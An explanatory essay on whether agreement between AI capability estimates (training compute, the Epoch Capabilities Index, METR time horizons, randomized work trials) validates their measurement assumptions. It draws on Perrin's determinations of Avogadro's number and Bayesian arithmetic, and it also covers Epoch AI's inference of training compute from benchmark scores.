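# Whether agreement between independent estimates of AI capability validates their assumptions

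## What the estimates are and what each assumes

An AI capability estimate is a number, produced by a stated method, that is meant to measure how capable an AI system is. Companies, governments and forecasters use these estimates to compare systems and to judge how fast AI is advancing. Some estimates are based on the amount of computation used to train a system. Others are based on its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), on the length of the tasks it can complete, or on trials in which people use it for their ordinary work.

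All of these methods depend on measurement assumptions, which must hold for a method's output to mean what people take it to mean. For example, someone who treats a coding score as a sign of programming ability assumes that the test problems resemble real programming and that the system was not trained on the answers. Such assumptions are hard to check directly because nobody has a true value of capability to compare the estimate with. Forecasters therefore often check one method against another.

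OpenAI released o3 and its successor, GPT-5, in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which o3 scores 2.51 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long software tasks take people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts that length at about 110 minutes for o3, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts it at about 137 minutes for GPT-5. Both methods place GPT-5 somewhat above o3.

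On this evidence, agreement between the two estimates does little to validate their assumptions. GPT-5 is the newer model, and newer models tend to do better on most tests, so ranking the models by release date would have given the same order. A shared rise over time makes two measures correlate even if they measure different things. Two methods are also independent only to the extent that an error in one does not make the same error more likely in the other. Both of these methods rely on self-contained test tasks with clear criteria of success, so if AI systems do better on such tasks than on ordinary work, both estimates will overstate the models' abilities.

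### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers often do not publish the figure, and outsiders have to work it out. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for that research organisation's database of AI models, describes two main routes. One is to count the operations:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

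Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the word fragments it trains on, counted again each time the training run repeats them. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4 more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that activate only part of their network for each token (a design known as mixture of experts), only the active parameters count.

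The other route starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, typically 30–50% in large runs. OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumes a peak speed of 125 × 10¹² operations per second and a utilization of 0.3, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A utilization of 0.5 would give 1.35 × 10²². The peak speed is also partly a guess, because it depends on the number format, which OpenAI did not report. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information to do so.

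It labels the values it records by their 90% confidence intervals: "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The top of a speculative interval is therefore almost a thousand times the bottom. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and how long training took.

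One of Epoch AI's worked examples shows that a cross-check can miss an error in an input both estimates share. For the original Transformer of 2017, the ancestor of current language models, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer and gets about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut formula, applied to the reported 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from the model's word tables, which hold parameters but need almost no arithmetic. The two counts agree well within a factor of 3, but both use the same figure for the training data, 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each. If that figure were ten times too high, both counts would be ten times too high and would agree just as closely.

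Even a perfect count of operations measures what went into a model. To treat it as a capability estimate one must assume that equal compute buys roughly equal capability, and this is plausible only among models of similar algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute is needed to reach a given capability. Developers find better training methods over time, so an old model and a new one with the same compute can differ a great deal. (It is also possible to go the other way and infer a model's compute from its scores, in which case the scores can no longer serve as a check on the compute.)

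### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score per model, fitted statistically to results on many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A single benchmark is useful only over a limited range. Two weak models may both score near zero on a hard mathematics test although one is much better than the other, and two strong models may both score near 100% on an easy test. The index gets round this by linking easy and hard benchmarks through the models that have taken several of them. The formula is:

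score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It is the assumed link function, which converts the difference between capability and difficulty into an expected score. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply the expected score changes with capability.

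Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI; at 150 it should score 59% and 72%. A model's capability must rise by about 35 points for its score to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only by about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

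The fitting procedure estimates C, D and α together by looking for the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so only about a fifth of the table was filled. The scores do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. For example, adding 10 to every C and every D changes no prediction. Epoch AI settles both by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. (The values of 2.51 and 2.65 above are on the paper's older scale.) The fit uses only benchmark scores, not training compute or release dates, so a mistake in a compute estimate cannot affect the index.

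The index assumes that one number can stand for a model's ability. Ho and colleagues grant that this is not strictly true and adopt it for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The spacing of the scale also depends on assuming that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from being shifted and stretched. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The scores alone don't establish this, because a different curve would order the models in much the same way but space them differently. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would raise the index without a matching gain in ability.

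### The time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. To measure it, Kwa and colleagues first had professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human time of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. For each system they fitted a logistic curve:

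probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the predicted success rate is 50%. For a system with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 (with natural logarithms), the curve predicts 80% success on tasks of about 24 minutes, which is the system's 80% horizon. It predicts 23% success on tasks of eight hours. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

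A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not mean that the system has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

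METR's formula closely resembles the one behind the ECI, but the ECI infers task difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR fixes it beforehand by timing people. This is why METR's results are in minutes and hours. METR must therefore assume that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems on average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the estimand, the quantity that the method tries to estimate. Let p(t) be a system's average success rate on tasks of human time t, drawn from a specified pool of tasks. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) equals one half. This definition requires only that success falls steadily as t grows. To estimate p(t), METR also assumes that it has a logistic shape, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian criticise.

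The human times have problems too. In METR's later suite of 228 tasks, 29% lacked valid measured times and were given an expert's estimate instead. The times also depend on who does the work. When METR gave contractors some real issues from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. The AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

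The method also becomes unreliable when models succeed on nearly every task in the suite. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November 2026 update. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

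### Trials of real work

In a randomized trial of real work, people do tasks they would have done anyway. Researchers randomly choose the tasks for which workers may use AI, and record how long each task takes. Because the assignment is random, the two groups of tasks should differ on average only in access to AI, and a difference in time larger than chance would produce is an effect of that access. The result is usually a ratio. If comparable tasks take 60 minutes without AI and 48 with it, the ratio is 0.8 and AI has saved a fifth of the time. Some trials randomize people instead of tasks, or measure the amount or quality of the output.

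The estimate here measures how much a system helps particular people with particular work. That depends on their skill with the tool and on the time they spend writing instructions and checking the results. No formula converts a time ratio into a time horizon, because a system might complete few of the tasks alone and still save hours, or pass many tests and save no time because its work needs so much correction.

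Companies' records of how their staff use AI are related evidence, but they lack the randomization. Employees choose which tasks to give an AI system, so the records reflect those choices as well as the system's ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses such records from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark-based horizons greatly overstate what AI achieves in practice.

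| Method | What the number describes | Main measurement assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | The parameter and token counts, or the hardware details, are right. Equal compute buys similar capability, so the models compared have similar algorithmic efficiency. |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General performance across many benchmarks | One number can represent a model's ability. All benchmarks share one link function, apart from difficulty and slope. Developers have not tuned their models to the tests. |
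| Time horizon | Human time of tasks that a model completes with a given probability | Human time tracks difficulty for AI. Success falls along a logistic curve in log time. The people timed are a suitable reference group, and the tasks resemble the work of interest. |
| Randomized trial of real work | Effect of access to AI on time or output | Workers keep to their assignment. The recorded time or output captures what matters about the work. The result carries over to other workers, tasks and systems. |

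### Order, gap and rate

"The two methods agree" can mean that they agree on the order of the models, the size of the gaps between them, or the rate of change over time.

Agreement on order is the weakest kind of agreement. Two measures can rank a hundred models identically and still differ on whether the latest one is a small or a large improvement, because any rescaling that keeps larger numbers larger preserves the order.

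Adding GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023, to the earlier example shows how much more a gap involves. Ho and colleagues give it a score of 1.60, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a time horizon of 4 minutes. On the benchmark scale, the step from o3 to GPT-5 is 13% of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It is 20% in minutes of time horizon and 6% in the logarithm of minutes, though these two shares are rough because the horizons come from different editions of METR's task suite. Whether the two methods agree about the size of that step therefore depends on which conversion between the scales one accepts. An analyst can fit a conversion to the data, but the fit forces the two scales to match on average, so the evidence for or against agreement is how far individual models deviate from it.

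Two estimates can agree on how fast time horizons are growing even when they disagree on how long the horizons are. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, and the 80% horizon every 204 days, even though the 80% horizon was several times shorter. Similarly, if every human time in METR's suite were five times too long, every horizon would be five times too long, but the doubling time would not change. Matching doubling times therefore cannot reveal an error that affects all task times by the same factor. Comparing doubling times is better at exposing errors that vary with task length. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect the cause is SWE-bench Verified's time estimates, which may understate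 how long contractors need, especially on the easier tasks. That would make the earlier models' horizons look too short and the growth since then look too fast.

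## Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number

Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a gram-molecule of a substance, which is 18 grams for water and 32 grams for oxygen. The modern value is about 60.2 × 10²². In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Jean Perrin described thirteen ways to calculate it, from phenomena as different as the blue of the sky and the decay of radium, and they gave similar answers. Nobody could see a molecule at the time, and some scientists doubted that molecules existed. Philosophers of science use the case as their standard example of agreement between methods. It is simpler than a comparison of AI capability estimates in one respect, because all thirteen methods gave the same quantity in the same unit, so nobody had to choose a conversion between scales.

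### Thirteen routes to one number

Perrin began his own measurements in 1908 with Brownian movement, the ceaseless, irregular motion of microscopic grains suspended in a liquid. A first experiment gave 67 × 10²² for Avogadro's number. Three longer series, covering about 13,000 grains, gave 70.5 × 10²². Coko's *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* lists the other values physicists had reached by the end of 1908.

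| Basis of the estimate | N (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | about 70 |
| Charge of the electron, Cavendish Laboratory | 43 to 96 |
| Heat radiation, Planck | 61 |
| Heat radiation, Lorentz | 77 |
| Radioactivity, Rutherford | 62 to 77 |
| Brownian grains at different heights, Perrin | 70.5 |

The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, but this spread is small given that, according to Perrin, the quantity he measured could in principle have had any value from zero to infinity. Later results lay closer together. In 1909 he used about 3,000 recordings of the sideways movement of grains, and got 70.5 × 10²² again. By 1913, when his book *Les Atomes* appeared, four calculations from the radioactivity of radium gave roughly 60, 62, 62 and 71 × 10²². Castellani's *Convergence strategies for theory assessment* quotes the book's conclusion that the agreement gave the real existence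 of the molecule "a probability bordering on certainty".

### How three of the routes work

The height method treats the grains as if they were very large molecules. Air is denser at sea level than on a mountain because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion spreads them out. Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, reasoned that identical grains in water should thin out with height in the same way. In a thin horizontal slice of the liquid, the grains' net weight must balance the difference in the pressure they exert from below and above. This gives

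(2/3) W ln(n₀/n) = φ(Δ − δ)gh

where n₀ and n are the concentrations of grains at two levels a height h apart, W is a grain's mean energy of motion, φ is its volume, Δ and δ are the densities of the grain and the liquid, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Everything except W can be measured. Perrin then assumed that a grain has the same mean energy as a gas molecule at the same temperature. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, puts that energy at (3/2)(RT/N), where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. Substituting it gives

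N = RT ln(n₀/n) / (φ(Δ − δ)gh)

Suppose the grains have a radius of 0.212 micrometres and are denser than water by 0.207 grams per cubic centimetre, and that at 20 °C their concentration halves with every 30 micrometres of height. The formula then gives 69 × 10²² for Avogadro's number. The result is sensitive to grain size because volume grows with the cube of the radius. If the radius were 5% larger, the same counts would give 60 × 10²². Perrin admitted that one could not assert the equality of energies "without hesitation", but thought it plausible enough to test.

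The displacement method uses a formula that Einstein published in 1905. Earlier experimenters had tried to measure the speed of the grains, but a grain changes direction far too often for anyone to follow its real path. Mayo (1996), in *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*, notes that those attempts gave energies 100,000 times too small. Einstein's formula needs only the straight-line distance between a grain's position at the start and end of an interval t:

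N = RTt / (3πηa⟨x²⟩)

Here η is the viscosity of the liquid, a is the radius of the grain and ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared displacement along one direction. The formula assumes, among other things, that Stokes's law, which gives the drag on a sphere moving slowly through a liquid, still holds for objects this small.

One of the radioactive routes comes close to plain counting. Radium emits alpha particles, which become helium atoms. Rutherford and Geiger counted the particles from the electrical pulses they caused, and arrived at 3.4 × 10¹⁰ per second for each gram of radium, or about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ in a year. Chemists collected the gas and found that a gram of radium by itself yields about 39 cubic millimetres of helium in a year. A gram-molecule of any gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres under standard conditions, so it must contain

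1.07 × 10¹⁸ × 22,400 / 0.039 ≈ 62 × 10²²

atoms of helium. This calculation assumes that each pulse marks one atom and that the chemists neither lost helium nor let in other gases. It involves no grains, no viscosity and no Stokes's law.

### The no-coincidence argument

Mayo quotes two well-known statements of the argument philosophers draw from these results. Wesley Salmon argued that if there were no molecules, the experiments would have nothing to do with one another, and their numerical agreement would be an astonishing coincidence. Nancy Cartwright was more concerned with experimental error. She thought any one of the thirteen phenomena would be convincing if physicists knew for certain how molecules produce it. Often they did not, so a result might be an artefact of the procedure. But it would be a coincidence if all the results were artefacts and still agreed so closely. Ian Hacking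 argued similarly that if microscopes that work on different physical principles show the same structure, they are unlikely to have created it.

These statements are mainly about whether the molecules and the value of N are real. Coko argues, both in his chapter and in *Jean Perrin and the philosophers' stories* (2020), that Perrin also used the agreement to defend his auxiliary assumptions, the premises that lead from an observation to a number. For the height method, these included the equality of energies, the extension of the gas laws to dilute suspensions, Stokes's law at microscopic scale, and the claim that molecular motion is the only cause of Brownian movement. No single experiment could have established both the value and the assumptions, because anyone who doubted the assumptions could reject the value, and Perrin could not defend the assumptions with a value that depended on them.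 A second method that reached the same value from different assumptions offered a way to avoid this circularity.

The value of the agreement depends on how independent the methods are, and Coko distinguishes two kinds of independence. Theoretical independence means the methods rest on different assumptions, and genetic independence means the researchers did not adjust their results to match one another. Perrin knew that critics might suspect such adjustment, and he considered himself lucky that most of the other determinations were made at the same time as his own, by researchers who did not know each other's results.

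The agreement could also have failed, and for a time it did. Three experimenters tried and failed to confirm Einstein's displacement formula. One of them, Victor Henri, filmed the grains in 1908 and concluded that the formula did not apply to them. Perrin trusted his height experiments, so he supposed that Einstein's derivation contained an unjustified assumption. Then his student Chaudesaigues measured the displacements of grains whose radius Perrin had already determined. According to the Einstein Papers' *Brownian Motion*, these results fitted the formula. Perrin had blamed the theory for an error in the earlier measurements.

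### Objections and replies

Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, argues that Perrin's work is better understood as grounding the kinetic theory empirically than as proving that molecules exist. Perrin showed that the theory's quantities could be determined from measurements and that different determinations agreed. But a physicist uses the kinetic theory to calculate N from counts of grains, so the count is a measurement of N only for someone who already applies that theory. Van Fraassen adds that Perrin modelled molecules as perfectly hard, elastic balls, although research had already shown this model to be inadequate. The agreement can hardly have shown that the model was true.

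The agreement is still informative, as van Fraassen himself points out, because readings interpreted using a law can still contradict it. For example, if R is unknown in the gas law PV = RT, a reading with P = 2, V = 3 and T = 30 gives R = 0.2, and so does a second reading with P = 3, V = 1 and T = 15. If the second temperature had been 11, R would have come out at 0.27 and the two readings would have contradicted the law.

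The kinetic theory failed a test of this kind. For a gas of smooth, rigid spheres, it predicts that the specific heat at constant pressure is 1.67 times the specific heat at constant volume, but experiments on common gases gave 1.4. Allowing for rotation and vibration did not remove the discrepancy, and in 1860 Maxwell wrote that it "overturns the whole hypothesis". Both this prediction and Perrin's height method depend on equipartition, the principle that energy divides equally, on average, among all the ways a system can move. The agreement Perrin found supported equipartition for grains moving through a liquid, but physicists were still arguing about specific heats in 1911. Agreement between methods supports a shared assumption only over the range where those methods use it.

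Unlike van Fraassen, Chen and Hricko accept in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality* that Perrin gave good reason to believe in molecules, though only in the minimal sense of discrete particles too small to see. But they go further than van Fraassen in holding that a determination of N cannot confirm the kinetic theory or Einstein's theory, because Perrin used those theories to obtain it.

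That seems right for a single determination, since a wrong formula would also have produced some number, but it is less convincing for a comparison. If Einstein's formula had been wrong by a factor of two, the displacement method would have given twice or half the value from the height method, unless the height formula had contained a matching error. The agreement is therefore evidence that each formula was numerically about right for these experiments. It doesn't establish that the theories behind the formulas are true, but it does provide what someone needs to trust the methods.

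Mayo objects on historical grounds. She agrees that Perrin argued from coincidence, especially to check delicate measurements, but holds that the success of the work on Brownian movement did not depend on the thirteen-way agreement. Experimenters had already ruled out many other causes of the movement one at a time. Perrin reports that Louis-Georges Gouy saw the same motion at night in the country as by day near a busy street, and that cutting the illumination a thousandfold did not change it. Mayo argues that without such checks Perrin would not have had a reliable value to compare with others. Robert Hudson has similarly suggested that Perrin trusted his height method most and used it to calibrate the other methods.

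Coko replies that the height experiments did convince Perrin early on, but he still needed the other results. A conflicting value would have reopened the question, as Henri's did, and newer methods, such as those based on heat radiation, relied on assumptions that nobody had tested much. The two accounts are fairly compatible. Direct checks gave each method some credibility, and the agreement among their results added more.

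### The gap between Perrin and Planck

Planck estimated N from the heat radiation that a black body, an ideal absorber of light, gives off at each wavelength. His formula for the spectrum contains the ratio R/N, so fitting it to measured spectra gives a value for N. The Einstein Papers, the published edition of Einstein's letters and writings, give Planck's figure as 61.75 × 10²² and the one Perrin called most probable as 70.5 × 10²², which is 14% higher.

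Einstein treated this difference as a discrepancy to explain, although it is good agreement by the standards of the table above. In *To Jean Perrin*, a letter of 11 November, Einstein (1909) called a precise determination of molecular size enormously important because it could test Planck's formula more rigorously than radiation measurements could. He suspected that Perrin had misjudged the size of his grains of gamboge, a plant resin. In the height formula, N is inversely proportional to grain volume. If the density was right, a true volume 14% larger than the measured one, or a radius about 4.5% larger, would have accounted for the whole discrepancy.

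Suspended spheres make a liquid more viscous, and Einstein proposed using this effect for a check that didn't require counting grains at different heights or following their movements. In the formula from his doctoral dissertation, the fractional increase in viscosity equals the fraction of the volume that the spheres occupy, multiplied by a coefficient of 1. Jacques Bancelin, who worked in Perrin's laboratory, measured the coefficient and reported 3.9. According to the Einstein Papers, Einstein went over his calculation, found no mistake and asked his collaborator Ludwig Hopf to check it again. He thought that either the theory contained an error or the suspended material took up more room than Perrin believed.

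Hopf found an error in the theory, and the corrected coefficient is 2.5. The error had also distorted the dissertation's estimate of N from the viscosity and diffusion of sugar solutions. Straumann (2005), in *On Einstein's Doctoral Thesis*, notes that the corrected N agrees with the value from black-body radiation. The Einstein Papers' *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions* gives the corrected N as 65.6 × 10²². Bancelin continued his experiments and got a lower coefficient, 2.9, from which he calculated an N of 70 × 10²².

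Bancelin's 2.9 is 16% above 2.5, close to the 14% needed to support Einstein's suspicion, which suggests but doesn't prove that he was right. Grains swollen with absorbed water would thicken the liquid more, but their net weight in it, which the height method depends on, would not increase. Neither Einstein nor Perrin pursued the remaining difference. More than a century later, a comparison with results from colloid and polymer science supported Einstein's view that the size of the grains caused the discrepancy.

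Perrin's height and displacement methods agreed to three figures on a value 17% above the modern one. Both used the same grains and the same measured radius. If that radius was 5% too small, the height method would overstate N by 17% and the displacement method by 5%, so the radius alone cannot explain both errors. Comparison with Planck's result, which did not involve grains, indicated that both methods were wrong, which comparing them with each other had not revealed.

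### The argument in numbers

A simple calculation shows how much agreement should change one's confidence. Suppose that each of two methods is sound with probability 0.6, and that whether one is sound has no bearing on the other. Before anyone compares the results, the probability that both are sound is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Suppose also that two sound methods agree 95% of the time, with the other 5% lost to ordinary measurement error. Let q be the chance that the results agree when at least one method is unsound. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that both are sound, given that they agree, is

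(0.36 × 0.95) / (0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × q)

| Chance of agreement if a method is unsound (q) | Both sound, after agreement | Each method sound, after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Agreement raises the probability that both methods are sound from 0.36 to 0.91 when q is 5%, but only to 0.52 when q is 50%. When q is 95%, unsound methods agree as often as sound ones, so the probability stays at 0.36. A test is more demanding when faulty methods are more likely to fail it.

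The value of q depends partly on what counts as agreement. Suppose a faulty method could put N anywhere within three powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Its estimate would fall within the Cavendish Laboratory's range, 43 to 96 × 10²², about 12% of the time, and within the range from Planck to Lorentz, 61 to 77 × 10²², about 3% of the time. The same closeness would mean much less if everyone already knew N to within 20%, because even a faulty method would then tend to give a similar value.

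Direct checks of the kind that Mayo stresses change the starting probabilities. If they raise the probability that each method is sound from 0.6 to 0.9, the probability that both are sound is 0.81 before any comparison. Agreement then raises it to 0.99 in the 5% case and to 0.89 in the 50% case. A weak comparison adds little, but the methods are credible without it.

In the 5% case, disagreement lowers each method's probability of being sound from 0.6 to 0.39. The probability that both are sound drops to about 0.03, which shows fairly clearly that something is wrong, but the two methods remain equally probable, so the disagreement doesn't identify which is unsound. A third method can separate them. Suppose it also has a 0.6 probability of being sound, and it agrees with the first method but not the second. If the three comparisons are treated as separate pieces of evidence, the first method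 rises to about 0.92 and the second falls to about 0.04. Einstein wanted the viscosity experiment to serve as this third method, although an error in his formula at first made it the faulty one.

These figures all concern assumptions whose failure would make the results differ. Agreement does not raise the probability of an assumption whose failure would shift both results by the same amount, such as the training-data figure behind both compute counts for the Transformer. For such an assumption, a probability of 0.8 before the comparison stays at 0.8. In the 5% case, the probability that the common value is right is then 0.91 × 0.8, or about 0.73, provided that this assumption is independent of the others.

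The four calculations from radium share an error. All of them use the count of 3.4 × 10¹⁰ alpha particles per second, and in each one N is directly proportional to that count. The modern figure is about 3.7 × 10¹⁰, so the count was about 8% too low and lowered all four results by the same proportion. Comparing the results could not have revealed this, however closely they had agreed. Marie Curie and André Debierne provided a better check by repeating the helium measurement with polonium and making their own count of alpha particles. They got 65 × 10²² for N.

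Most pairs of methods share some sources of error but not all. Bayesian work on varied evidence shows that reducing this overlap does not always make agreement stronger evidence. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled an unreliable source as one that answers at random. In their model, two matching reports from one source can be stronger evidence than matching reports from two separate sources, because a source that answers at random is unlikely to repeat itself. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), François Claveau modelled unreliable sources as systematically biased instead. A biased source repeats its mistake, so two separate sources are again better than one consulted twice. But when Claveau allowed for degrees of independence, he found that more independence still did not always give stronger support.

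To see why, suppose in the earlier example that the two methods are always sound or unsound together, with a probability of 0.6 that they are sound. If unsound methods go wrong at random and agree only 5% of the time, agreement raises the probability that a given method is sound from 0.6 to 0.97, slightly more than the 0.95 it would reach if the methods were independent. If unsound methods make the same mistake and agree 95% of the time, the probability stays at about 0.6. The two cases differ only in whether the methods' errors coincide. It is therefore more useful to ask how a particular error would change each result than to ask in general whether the methods are independent. In Perrin's case, a small error in the radius would have moved the height result about three times as far as the displacement result, so comparing the two could expose a large error in the radius but would easily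 miss a small one.

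## Training compute inferred from benchmark scores

When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, outsiders can infer it from the model's benchmark scores. This is useful when nothing better is available, but the estimate will agree with those scores whether or not it is right.

Epoch AI at first left such gaps unfilled. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. It put another 86 in a separate table because Epoch AI could not confirm their training details, and gave Anthropic's Claude 3 as an example of a model with unknown compute. Epoch AI later compiled a list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold for identifying models that pose "systemic risks". For several well-known models on that list, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it inferred the compute from benchmark scores, a procedure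 it calls imputation.

### The procedure

Epoch AI starts with models whose compute is known. It collects their scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. A simple version is

score = σ(k(log₁₀ compute − m))

where σ is the logistic function, k sets the steepness, and the curve reaches 50% when compute equals 10ᵐ. To estimate the compute of an undisclosed model, one solves the same equation for compute:

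log₁₀ compute = m + (1/k) ln(score / (1 − score))

Suppose m is 25 and k is 1. A model that scores 60% then has an estimated training compute of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose two other benchmarks give estimates of 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵. The final estimate for the model is the median of the three, 3.5 × 10²⁵, so a single odd result has little influence.

The estimate becomes less reliable as scores approach 100%. On the curve above, a rise from 60% to 65% multiplies the estimated compute by 1.6, but a rise from 90% to 95% multiplies it by 5.6. When scores are high, a few lucky answers can therefore change the estimate a great deal.

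To test the method's accuracy, Epoch AI leaves out a model or model family with known compute, fits the curves to the rest, and estimates the compute of what it left out.

| Left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
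| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Whole Llama 3 family, first model | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Whole Llama 3 family, second model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Whole Llama 3 family, third model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to separate a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP from one trained with 10²⁶, but a weak basis for applying a legal threshold of 10²⁵. Two models in the table used less compute than the threshold but got estimates above it. Epoch AI's figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an error of average size could put the true value below the threshold.

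Finally, Epoch AI combines the imputed figure with any other evidence. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it used imputation and hardware details to arrive at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it lists an imputed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP beside a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI infers from a nearly identical description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cost that training that model took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The imputed figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls inside that range, but this is only weak support for it, because a figure two and a half times higher or lower would also fit.

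### Efficiency counted as compute

The method assumes that the undisclosed model gets as much from each operation as the models used to fit the curves. If it gets more, the extra performance appears in the estimate as extra compute:

imputed compute = actual compute × relative efficiency

Relative efficiency here means how many times less compute the model needs than the reference models to reach the same score.

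To infer training compute from benchmark scores, Epoch AI fits a curve to models of similar algorithmic efficiency, because mixing efficiencies can skew the estimates. Suppose half the reference models were old ones that needed ten times as much compute as new ones for the same score. A curve fitted to the whole set would run roughly midway between the two groups on a logarithmic scale, so it would overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of about three. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI kept only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, meaning those that scored higher than a curve fitted to Llama 3 alone would predict from their compute.

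The restriction reduces the error but does not remove it. Epoch AI thought the undisclosed models were likely to be more efficient than Llama 3. It did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and algorithmic progress would have made its compute look too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do more computation when answering and may follow a different relation between training compute and scores. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques can reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. A curve fitted to older models could therefore overstate a reasoning model's compute by a factor of about ten.

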